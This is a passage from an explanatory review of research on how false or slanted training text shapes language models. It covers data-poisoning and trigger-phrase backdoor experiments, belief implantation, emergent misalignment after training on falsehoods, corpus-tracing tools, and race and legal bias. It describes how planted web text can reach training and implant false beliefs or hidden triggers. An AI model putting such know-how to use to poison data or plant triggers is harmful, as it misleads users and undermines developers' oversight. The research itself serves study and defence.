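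| *Believe It or Not* | 70 billion parameters, continual pretraining | Varied documents about one fact | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | False belief emerges, later for implausible claims |
| *Misinformation Without Triggers* | 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, continual pretraining | Single sentences | 1,000 sentences per fact | False answer preferred in 95.8–100% of direct questions |
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, full pretraining | Documents containing a trigger phrase | About 250 documents | Malfunction when the phrase appears |

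### Share, count and competition

Alber's 0.001 percent of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would be 59 million tokens, or about 118,000 articles of 500 tokens each. This is far more than 250 documents, even though "0.001 percent" sounds like the smaller amount. A larger corpus gives protection only if the outcome depends on the share of false text rather than the number of false documents, because then anyone spreading a falsehood has to write more as the corpus grows.

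Souly and colleagues could tell these possibilities apart because they varied the size of the corpus while keeping the number of planted documents fixed. None of the belief experiments in the table did this. A share of 0.001 percent in one corpus is also a fixed number of tokens, so Alber's result fits either account.

For beliefs, the balance of true and false text on the same subject may matter more than either figure. In Tian and Rizoiu's training text for the two smallest models, each target country's true capital appeared in 465 statements. When they added 500 statements naming a false capital, these made up 52 percent of the total, and the models preferred the false capital in 54.5 percent of cases. With 1,000 false statements, the share rose to 68 percent and the models preferred the false capital every time, though there were only 33 cases per model at each dose. Krestnikov's coherent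 errors followed the same pattern. But Churina's models gave fewer false answers than true ones at an even split, so the balance doesn't fully explain the results.

If competition from accurate text does matter, the same number of false articles is far more dangerous on an obscure subject than on a famous one. Fifty false articles could be most of what a corpus contains about a rare disease, but they would be a tiny share of the pages that name the capital of France. For a common myth, larger crawls collect more copies of the myth and more corrections, so a larger corpus doesn't necessarily change the balance between them.

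Someone who plants text also can't be sure how much of it will reach training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, show that people can get text into web corpora by posting it in public discussion areas on websites. They also developed an analysis called HALFLIFE to estimate how much planted text survives crawling and curation. Only the text that survives can affect the model, and this can be much less than what someone posted.

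### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Most of these tests ask a model about the false fact directly. Tian and Rizoiu built a game called Guess the Capital to test whether the model's answer predicts how it behaves when a decision depends on the fact.

They began by training copies of the same model on the same true background statements. One copy also received statements naming the true capitals of eleven countries, while another received false statements about those capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", in the same positions and sentence patterns. In experiments with the smaller models, they also trained a second truthful copy with a different random seed to measure how much two truthful models disagree by chance. None of the training text mentioned the game.

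Each round uses a board of eight cities: the true capital, the false one and six others. Every city has a code of seven binary digits. For each digit, a question names the four cities with a 1 in that position and asks whether the country's capital is among them. The model never sees the board. The software compares the model's probabilities of "true" and "false" for those four cities with its probabilities for the other four, which cancels any general tendency to answer "true".

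The model's seven answers form a code, and a fixed rule picks the city whose code is closest to it. Any two cities' codes differ in four places, so a single wrong answer doesn't change the result. For Berlin to beat Paris, at least three of the four answers that separate them must match Berlin's code, or two if the tie-break favours Berlin. Because the rule is fixed, the pick can change only if the model's answers change.

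The table gives the results for 1,000 extra statements per country, in percent:

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False city picked, after true / false training | True city picked, after true / false training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100.0 | 6.9 / 21.3 | 56.5 / 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100.0 | 1.6 / 5.6 | 88.7 / 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2 | 1.8 / 4.9 | 91.4 / 87.6 |
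| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 96.4 | 2.4 / 6.8 | 84.7 / 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4 | 1.1 / 2.8 | 95.8 / 88.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6 | 3.1 / 13.4 | 88.1 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6 | 0.3 / 2.7 | 99.4 / 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear, 48 billion | 95.8 | 2.6 / 6.4 | 84.2 / 78.9 |

When asked directly, all eight models almost always preferred the false capital. In the game, false training raised the rate of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The error-correcting code explains some but not most of this gap. On a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model's answer matched the false one on 42.4 percent of boards, compared with 27 to 29 percent for truthful models. A more likely reason is that the direct questions closely resemble the training sentences, so they partly measure whether the model can complete a sentence it has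 seen many times.

Counting only false picks also understates the harm. Gemma picked the true city 26.4 points less often after false training, while its false picks rose by only 10.3 points. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the closest code may belong to a third city, so the mistake looks unrelated to the false training.

A correct direct answer doesn't show that the false text had no effect. At 500 false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 rounds in which the pick moved from the true city to the false one, whereas two truthful copies differed in this way in only three rounds on average. The true capital fell from about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one to about 1.2 times as probable, a drop that a test would miss if it recorded only which answer ranks higher.

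In another test, the researchers asked for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When 1.5-billion-parameter models had to name the capital first, they gave the false city's currency or continent on 63 of 231 questions. When they answered without naming it, this happened once. A falsehood may therefore do more harm in systems that write out intermediate steps, because the written error becomes input for the next step. (A companion experiment with Facebook posts about Australian bushfires found that models could keep a misleading story after losing its number.)

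### What training on the truth repaired

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to reverse the effect in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In this experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones instead of appearing beside them. After 2,048 updates on correct statements, the models again preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of direct comparisons, but in the game they picked the true city only 10.8 percent of the time. Guessing would give 12.5 percent, and clean models given the same correction reached 88.4 percent.

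Before the correction, 81.1 to 93.5 percent of the models' picks were correct. Afterwards their answers were close to random, even on questions where it made no difference which capital the model believed in. A hidden belief in the false capital does not explain this, since the corrected models picked the false city on just 25 of 825 boards. The false training followed by the correction had somehow damaged their ability to answer this type of question.

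The result is also not yet a general rule, since restoring a fact without restoring the decisions based on it has been demonstrated in only one small model. When false statements had appeared beside the true ones, as they usually would in a web corpus, corrected models still picked the true city 82.7 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent before the correction. Llama and Gemma often failed the decision tasks after correction even when they had never seen false statements, so their results can't isolate the effect of the false training.

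### How firmly and how widely a false fact takes hold

Slocum and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how deeply models absorb false claims. After training on 40,000 documents about baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, their models used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven. The claim also affected their rough estimates of a bakery's equipment budget. The models mostly kept their false beliefs through four turns of debate with another model, and also when a prompt told them that their recent training had been false. Letting the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference.

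The type of text probably explains much of the contrast with Guess the Capital. Tian and Rizoiu used five sentence patterns, while Slocum and colleagues used articles, textbook passages and other documents that spelled out the consequences of the claim. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but reduced their variety, down to paraphrases of one description, the models' answers to direct questions hardly changed, but their use of the claim in related tasks dropped sharply. The choice of fact also matters, since models have learned the capital of France much more firmly than the details of an obscure news event.

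Even training on varied documents did not firmly implant every false claim. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter test, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate 20 implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. A probe can respond to quirks of artificial text, so detecting a falsehood does not prove that the model treated it as false.

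*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a smaller experiment on whether false facts spread to related beliefs. It used similar documents, Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a probe that scores statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In the larger model, training on false baking instructions raised the target claim's score from 0.09 to 0.47, while the score for related claims fell from 0.47 to 0.45. The claim that mathematical results depend on location affected related claims more. Its own score rose by 0.54, while related claims gained 0.16 and their negations lost 0.26. A third claim, about a new dwarf planet, was a poor test because the probe scored it at 0.85 before training.

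Scores for related claims rose in all three experiments with the smaller model, but scores for unrelated claims changed too, so part of the apparent spread may come from a general disturbance to the model. In the larger model, the gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements also narrowed, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The post attributes this to false content, since training on neutral and truthful conversations did not narrow the gap. But training on mathematics problems with no planted falsehoods narrowed it to 0.75, so a shift to specialised text could be responsible.

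### Training a model against what it knows

Training on false text can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Researchers had already found that training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful or hostile answers on other subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested whether harmless falsehoods have the same effect.

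Researchers trained Qwen3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mild trivia error was that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and an extreme one was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4 percent after training on mildly wrong mathematics and more than 60 percent after training on the most wrong mathematics, although the model's general ability held up well.

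Extreme errors are also bizarre, so the model might have learned to act like an unserious or deceitful speaker. Another experiment, using twelve recent news events, reduces this problem by keeping the false claim the same and changing the prompt used to generate the training answers. One prompt told the model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other described a coherent world in which the outcome was true. The researchers then deleted the prompts and trained the model on the answers alone.

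Both versions taught the model to state the falsehood, but the coherent world produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Under the other version, misalignment was higher when a probe still ranked the truth more strongly above the falsehood. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions, excluding one outlying event. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the model becomes misaligned from stating what it does not believe. If so, an amount of false text that changes a model's answers without changing its belief could have worse side effects than a larger amount that changes both. This remains a hypothesis because it rests on a correlation and only 12 events. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, and used question-and-answer pairs rather than ordinary documents.

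### From continual pretraining to full pretraining

Only Alber's and Souly's experiments concern pretraining. The others take a finished model and train it further on text with a high concentration of false statements. In Guess the Capital, false statements made up about 35 percent of the tokens when there were 1,000 statements per country, and in *Layer of Truth* they made up as much as 100 percent. In pretraining, the same statements would be scattered among trillions of other tokens, and later text could weaken what the model had learned from them. The experiments on finished models can therefore exaggerate the effect that a given number of documents would have in pretraining.

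Studies that only overwrite well-known facts in a finished model may also understate the effect of false text. Such a model has already learned that Paris is the capital of France, so the false text has to displace that answer. During pretraining, a false claim can appear before the true one, or the true one may never appear. These studies therefore reveal little about how easily a model learns a falsehood when it hasn't yet learned the truth.

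Model size has no consistent effect either. In *Layer of Truth*, the largest model gave the most false answers, about 64 percent at the heaviest doses. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs were as deep or deeper in larger models. In Guess the Capital, however, the rise in false picks shrank from 14.4 points in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 3.1 in the 3-billion-parameter one. The rise was 10.3 points in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. These results are too inconsistent to extrapolate to the largest commercial models.

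The evidence applies most directly to developers who continue training a finished model on specialised or recent text, because the experiments used this kind of training. It is also more relevant to the late stages of a large training run than to the first, because the late stages use less text and the same number of false documents makes up a larger share of it. Ten thousand documents of 500 tokens would be 0.000085 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining text, but 0.005 percent of the 100 billion tokens in its midtraining stage.

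## How can an error be traced back to the training data?

In the experiments with planted text, the researchers knew which false sentences each model had received. Someone who meets an error in an ordinary chatbot has only the wrong answer and must work backwards from it, usually without access to the corpus. Showing that the training data caused the answer takes evidence of four links:

1. Presence: the false or slanted text is in the corpus that the developers used.
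2. Learning: the model has absorbed it.
3. Effect: the model answers differently from one that never learned it.
4. Survival: the difference remains in the product people use, after post-training and with whatever instructions and search tools the company has added.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A model may be trained on a sentence once among trillions of tokens and retain nothing of it. It may continue a passage that contains an error word for word and still answer questions on the subject correctly. Post-training may teach a chatbot to reject a claim that its base model repeats.

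### Searching the corpus

If the training data is public, a search can show that an error appears in it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a chatbot's answer with everything the model trained on, which for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model is 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading through that much text for each answer would take far too long, so the tool uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary sorts words. One of the two entries next to where a phrase from the answer would go in this list shares the longest possible opening with it, so a single lookup finds the longest match that starts at a given word. The tool then multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which are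 long phrases of uncommon words. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how well their vocabulary fits the conversation. Tracing an answer of average length takes about 4.5 seconds.

When Olmo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, for instance, the tool found the same words in the corpus, and the user could open the web page they came from. The index includes post-training data, so a match can also show which stage of training contained a phrase. One line of arithmetic in an Olmo answer also appeared in the post-training data.

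Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer. The model may have learned the same fact from many paraphrases and retained nothing from the document displayed. The matches are also sometimes off topic. An expert who rated the relevance of an early version's results from 0 to 3 gave the top document an average of 1.9.

Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after changing the names in it. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points below a competing method's, because each changed name split the match into short fragments that also appear in many other files. False claims in ordinary prose vary at least as much in wording, and a slant may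 have no characteristic phrase to search for.

### Completion tests, influence functions and retraining

In a completion test, the researcher gives the model the start of a known text and checks whether it produces the rest. This does not require access to the corpus. If the model reproduces a long or unusual passage, it has very probably seen the text, but it may have guessed a short, predictable one. A failed test is only weak evidence that a claim was absent from the training data, since a model can learn a claim from many paraphrases without being able to recite any of them. Researchers have used both completion tests and phrase searches on state-coordinated media.

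Influence functions address the effect of individual documents. They estimate how the loss on an answer t would change if a training document z counted slightly more:

influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which lists how much the loss on z would change with each of the model's weights, and ∇L(t) is the same for the answer. The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the training loss and corrects for how sharply that loss curves in each direction. A negative result means that counting z more heavily in training would make the answer more likely.

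For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document they want to compare. Liu and colleagues call the method intractable for trillion-token corpora. It is more practical for ranking a shortlist of documents. But the ranking can still mislead if the model learned a myth from ten thousand pages, each of which had little effect alone.

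Retraining gives the most direct evidence that suspect text affected a model, because the researcher can compare the model with a matched control that never saw the text. Tian and Rizoiu did this on a small scale with capital cities, but repeating the full pretraining of a commercial model to test one claim would be extremely expensive.

It takes less computation to compare models that already differ in their training text. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) introduced a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens and compared models trained on it with models trained on general web text. The healthcare models prescribed opioids too often for American Indian, Alaska Native, Middle Eastern and North African patients and too rarely for elderly patients, while the web models showed other patterns. This suggests that the choice of corpus matters, but the comparison can't identify the documents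 responsible because the corpora differ in nearly everything.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

By April 2025, 22 scientific papers had included "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that resembles "scanning electron microscopy", a common way of imaging very small structures. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist pointed out the phrase in a paper on wastewater in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then found more examples, mostly with authors from Iran. He also found a possible origin in a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" appears directly opposite "electron microscopy" and software that ignores the gap between columns would join them. Magazinov guessed that an AI model had picked up the phrase from a scan misread this way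 and passed it on to people who used the model to write papers.

In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two origins. The first is a pair of 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* whose digital versions contain the error. The second is unrelated to digitization. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. One publisher later corrected a paper to read "scanning electron microscopy", which fits a mistranslation.

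The researchers gave several models snippets of the 1950s papers to complete. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 (2020) consistently did. In a published example from GPT-3.5, the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it.

Snoswell and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, based on what developers had disclosed about each model's training data. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* points out that they could reach this conclusion only because OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 names Common Crawl as a source. Nobody outside OpenAI has searched the filtered copy that the company used. GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so size is another possible reason for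 the difference between them.

The test is good evidence of learning, because nobody would expect a model to guess this phrase. It is weaker evidence about normal use, because the prompts led straight up to the phrase and were not ordinary questions about microscopy. The growing number of papers containing it suggests that authors were getting the phrase from models, but some may have copied it from earlier papers or made the Farsi mistake again.

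No published test appears to cover models newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are now several generations old. A new test would be harder to interpret because the web now contains many articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense, and a model might have learned to complete it from those articles.

### Race-based medicine

Respected institutions taught some medical claims about race for decades, whereas nobody defended "vegetative electron microscopy" as a scientific concept before it spread. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, an equation for this estimate published in 1999 included race on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. A 2009 successor multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. The adjustment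 makes their kidneys look healthier than they are and can delay treatment. Kidney medicine had dropped it by 2021, and two major respiratory societies endorsed race-neutral lung equations in 2023, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims. All four chatbots made errors about kidney function and lung capacity and described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and white people. GPT-4 was right about pain thresholds every time, while Claude sometimes gave a biological explanation for a racial difference in them. All four correctly denied that white people have larger brains.

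Some answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 justified the kidney adjustment with the claim about muscle mass. When a model repeats the original rationale along with the wrong conclusion, that suggests the error came from its training data. But the chatbots also made up equations for kidney and lung function, so not every wrong formula came from an old textbook.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, found a more precise trace. They asked three models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients and fitted the answers to an equation of the same form as the official one:

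eGFR = μ × min(Scr/α, 1)^β₁ × max(Scr/α, 1)^β₂ × γ^age × δ [if female] × ε [if Black]

The eGFR is the estimated filtration rate, Scr is the creatinine level, and α is a fixed reference level for each sex. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so linear regression can recover the race factor ε. For GPT-4, ε was 1.153, which matches the 1.159 in the 2009 equation within the margin of error. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it was 1.008, which is almost no adjustment.

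For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the factor was 1.227, which Han and colleagues read as a possible sign of stronger bias. But a widely used earlier version of the equation multiplied by 1.212, so Claude may have learned from older texts. GPT-4 does not seem to have simply applied the 2009 equation either, since its estimates averaged 111.7 where the equation gave 97.4.

Searches of open corpora provide less support for the connection. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens modelled on the training text of Meta's first Llama model. They counted mentions of racial groups within 100-word windows around the names of 18 diseases. Black people accounted for 45.7 percent of these mentions but about 12 percent of the US population, though some of the matches may refer to the colour rather than to people. GPT-4 overrepresented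 Black patients even more when it wrote example cases.

GPT-4 overrepresented Hispanic patients among tuberculosis cases, although the RedPajama corpus underrepresented them. Hansen and colleagues call their evidence mixed on whether frequency in the training text determines the output. They counted associations between words, not the debunked claims themselves, and GPT-4's own corpus may differ from RedPajama. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark on the same kind of comparison between corpus and output, using the Pile.

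### Tests of newer models

In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) gave the same nine questions to Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. Its answers about lung capacity, brain size and the genetics of race contained no inappropriate race-based content, but some of the other problems remained. In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) asked models and medical trainees to rate 11 false statements about race and biology. Gemini Pro accepted 24 percent of them, the trainees accepted 12 percent, and GPT-4 accepted 9 percent.

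Research on more recent models mostly measures how they treat or depict patients, not whether they repeat the debunked claims. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. After correcting for multiple testing, they found no significant difference in any of 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient. The result is less certain for opioids than for pain ratings, because one of their two studies could not rule out opioid differences of about 20 percentage points. They contrast their findings with an older test that found significant differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Those models were not post-trained as assistants, so their training text is a more likely cause.

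*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's diagnostic accuracy on text cases, but did find some for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only four of the 108 comparisons were significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, and chance alone would produce about five.

Stereotypes in invented patients have not faded in the same way. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 cases of 18 conditions. They counted a condition as misrepresented if the share of any racial group was off by more than 20 percentage points. By this measure, o3-mini misrepresented 78 percent of conditions and DeepSeek-R1 misrepresented 89 percent, compared with 67 percent for GPT-4 in an earlier study. The models may be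 describing the most typical patient each time instead of producing a representative sample, which would exaggerate even an accurate association in the training data.

The two cases have different strengths and weaknesses:

| Link | "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Race-based medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | Faulty scans exist, and Common Crawl is the likely route | Decades of medical texts contain the claims, but nobody has located them in these chatbots' corpora |
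| Learning | Strong, from completion tests | Fairly strong for the kidney adjustment, weaker for the other claims |
| Effect | No retraining, but few other explanations | No retraining, and several other explanations |
| Survival | Shown up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | Shown in four chatbots of 2023, mixed results since |

### Closed corpora and other causes of bias

Most investigations only show that an error is present, because developers keep their corpora private. According to Snoswell and colleagues, copyright takedowns have hindered attempts to reconstruct some of these corpora, and Common Crawl is millions of gigabytes, too large for most researchers to process. Outsiders can search an open corpus, but it may lack the text that mattered or contain text that the developer filtered out. Outsiders also can't retrain a commercial model without the suspect documents. As Freethink notes, completion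 tests of this kind only help with errors that someone has already noticed.

A model's answer, biased or not, is by itself weak evidence of whether the pretraining text was biased. People who grade answers during post-training can introduce a preference that the text did not contain, or remove one that it did. Omiye and colleagues suggest that such feedback may explain why the chatbots did well on sensitive topics like the genetics of race.

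The wording of the prompt also affects the answer. The 2023 chatbots gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question mentioned race, and Bard answered a question about how to "estimate" kidney function but not one about how to "calculate" it. In Young and Matthews' tests, models gave the same white male patient the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and its settings. They also cite a clinical system that changed its decision in 8.7 percent of cases when researchers ran the same prompt again. Such variation also makes models' legal decisions difficult to audit.

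Errors from retrieved web pages can look exactly like errors learned from training data. Google's AI once advised people to put glue on pizza, and reporters traced the advice to a joke on Reddit. Google's AI Overviews search the web before they answer, so the joke could have come from a page fetched during that search, although Freethink presents it as an example of flawed training data. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* compared answers about heart failure, but Perplexity and Copilot searched the web while ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not, so it could not attribute the differences to the models alone.

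## Do models inherit the biases of courts from legal texts?

Courts, like medical schools, have published claims about race and sex that their successors rejected. A textbook publisher can drop a discredited equation from the next edition, but an old judgment stays in the law reports unchanged after a later court overrules it. A developer who copies the reports therefore gets both decisions.

### What a legal corpus contains

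*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal text from 35 sources. It includes court opinions, lawyers' filings, statutes, regulations, contracts, casebooks and the decisions of government agencies. Most of the text comes from the United States, partly because licences elsewhere are stricter. For example, BAILII, an online archive of British and Irish judgments, forbids users to store copies.

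General corpora contain case law too. The Pile, which Alber's team used in their poisoning experiment, has a section of US court opinions called FreeLaw, and the Common Pile has a similar one. Olmo 3's list of sources doesn't include a legal category, so any court opinions in its training data probably came from web pages.

A judicial opinion explains and defends a decision, and the judge who writes it chooses which facts to include. In *Begay v. United States* (2008), the US Supreme Court considered whether drunk-driving convictions counted as violent felonies under a federal sentencing law. Justice Breyer's majority opinion briefly mentions that Larry Begay, a Navajo man, had threatened his sister and aunt with a rifle. Justice Alito's dissent adds that Begay had been drinking heavily, demanded money from his aunt, and repeatedly pulled the trigger of the unloaded gun. Neither account is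 false, and the added details do little to answer the legal question.

Political scientists have read passages like Alito's as drawing on the stereotype that nonwhite defendants are dangerous. A few selected opinions can't show how common this is. The same researchers counted votes in the Court's criminal procedure cases from 2005 to 2017 and found that the votes did not differ overall by the litigant's race, although the gap between liberal and conservative justices was widest for Black litigants.

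Published opinions are also an unusual sample of disputes. Pile of Law includes decisions of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. Every one of these involves a veteran asking for more benefits than the government has granted, so veterans who got what they wanted the first time don't appear. Most settlements and guilty pleas leave no opinion. A model trained on case law therefore learns mainly from disputes that someone continued to contest.

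In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Black Americans descended from enslaved people were not citizens. Henderson and colleagues kept such opinions in the collection and filtered almost none of the text. Some courts ask anyone who republishes their opinions to keep them accurate, and deleting names would break references to earlier cases. Insults in modern opinions mostly come from quoted evidence. A model that handles legal questions also needs the civil rights cases, including the unjust laws they describe.

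Automatic filters might have made the collection worse. *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) quotes a law against interracial marriage while striking it down. Four toxicity filters gave that quotation scores of 0.52 to 0.94, and each scored it higher than the central claim of *Dred Scott*, which got 0.26 to 0.54. A filter could therefore delete a decision against racial discrimination and keep one that defended it. Henderson and colleagues concede that subtler bias remains in the text and that they could not measure how much.

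### The word-embedding association test

Researchers can look for subtler bias by measuring which words appear in similar contexts. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word based on the words that appear near it in a corpus. Researchers compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

The word-embedding association test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, uses four lists of words. X and Y stand for two groups of people, for example through typical names, and A and B hold contrasting words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. For each name w, the test calculates how much closer it is to A than to B:

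s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

It then compares the two groups:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Here is an example with invented numbers and two names per group:

| Name | Mean similarity to pleasant words | Mean similarity to unpleasant words | s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First name in X | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
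| Second name in X | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| First name in Y | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Second name in Y | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.02 |

The group means are 0.10 and 0, and the standard deviation of the four values is 0.054, so d is 1.86. The scale runs from −2 to 2, and researchers treat 0.5 as a medium effect. If every value of s were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.86. A high d therefore means that the two groups' values overlap little, which can happen even when the association is weak.

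### Litigants' names in American opinions

In *Racial bias in legal language*, Rice, Rhodes and Nteta (2019) applied this approach to more than a million opinions from US state and federal appeal courts, with embeddings for over 400,000 words. African-American names appeared more often near unpleasant or negative words, and European-American names near pleasant or positive ones.

Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, used a corpus more than ten times as large, with over 12 million opinions dating back to 1650. They argue that the standard test suits legal text badly because it relies on first names, while judges typically give a litigant's full name once and then write "Mr. Bostock". Judges' own first names also appear in opinions, and women have historically received only 12.3 percent of federal judicial appointments,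 so a test of first names may partly measure who became a judge. Judges also express disapproval differently from other writers, using words like "meritless" and "erroneous" that the standard list of unpleasant words was not designed to cover.

With the original word lists, the racial effect was smaller in the embedding of the opinions (0.88) than in an embedding of general web text (1.41). The comparison is rough because the two embeddings came from different algorithms, and the effect in a harmless control test on flowers and insects was also smaller in the opinions (0.97, compared with 1.50).

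Matthews and colleagues then made lists for legal text. They took surnames that belong to a single racial group at least 90 percent of the time in the US census, added pronouns and words such as "man" and "woman", and compared them with legal terms of praise and criticism and with words for granting and denying a request. In the results for gender, a positive number means that the male words were closer to the first item in the column heading:

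| Words for men and women | Pleasant or unpleasant | Legal praise or criticism | Grant or deny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pronouns and common nouns | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Judges' first names | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| First names from the original test | 0.21 | −0.20 | 0.51 |

Female words were closer to the pleasant words on two of the three lists but further from "grant" on all three. Asian and Pacific Islander surnames were much closer than European surnames to pleasant words, but also to legal criticism. Hispanic surnames differed only slightly from European ones on pleasantness but did badly on both legal tests.

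Old opinions do not explain these results. Matthews and colleagues retrained the embeddings on opinions from 1954 onwards, from 1968 onwards and so on, with the last period covering only 2000 to 2020. African-American and Hispanic surnames had moderate to large negative associations on both legal tests in every period.

The word lists make the cause harder to identify. The "grant" list includes "affirm" and "sustain", and the "deny" list includes "vacate" and "overrule", but when a court affirms a conviction, the person who appealed has lost. The list of legal praise contains mostly words for people, such as "amiable" and "punctual", while the list of criticism contains mostly words for arguments, such as "baseless" and "untenable". If one group's surnames mostly belong to people making arguments in court and another's often belong to judges and lawyers too, the first group could look worse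 even if judges treated everyone alike.

The association could also reflect real outcomes. Courts reject most petitions from prisoners, so a group with many members in prison will appear near words for rejection. A model trained to predict the text can learn this association whether the unfairness lies in the judge's prose, in earlier policing or somewhere else.

Embeddings describe a corpus, and modern language models represent words in a more complex way, but there is some evidence that these models learn courts' habits. Henderson and colleagues trained a version of BERT, an early language model, on Pile of Law. They took about 500 paragraphs in which a court had protected someone's identity with a name like "Jane Doe", and made 100 copies of each with ordinary names. Their model preferred "Jane Doe" by about three points more than standard BERT did, and some advantage remained after they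 adjusted for its slightly stronger general preference for the name. However, the two models differ in their whole training text, and the habit is benign.

### Sentencing the same defendant 161 times

If models learn courts' biases and rely on them, changing a legally irrelevant detail should change their decisions. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested this with Chinese criminal cases. Their dataset, JudiFair, covers 65 attributes with 161 possible values in total. It contains one version of each of 1,100 real judgments for every value, or 177,100 versions.

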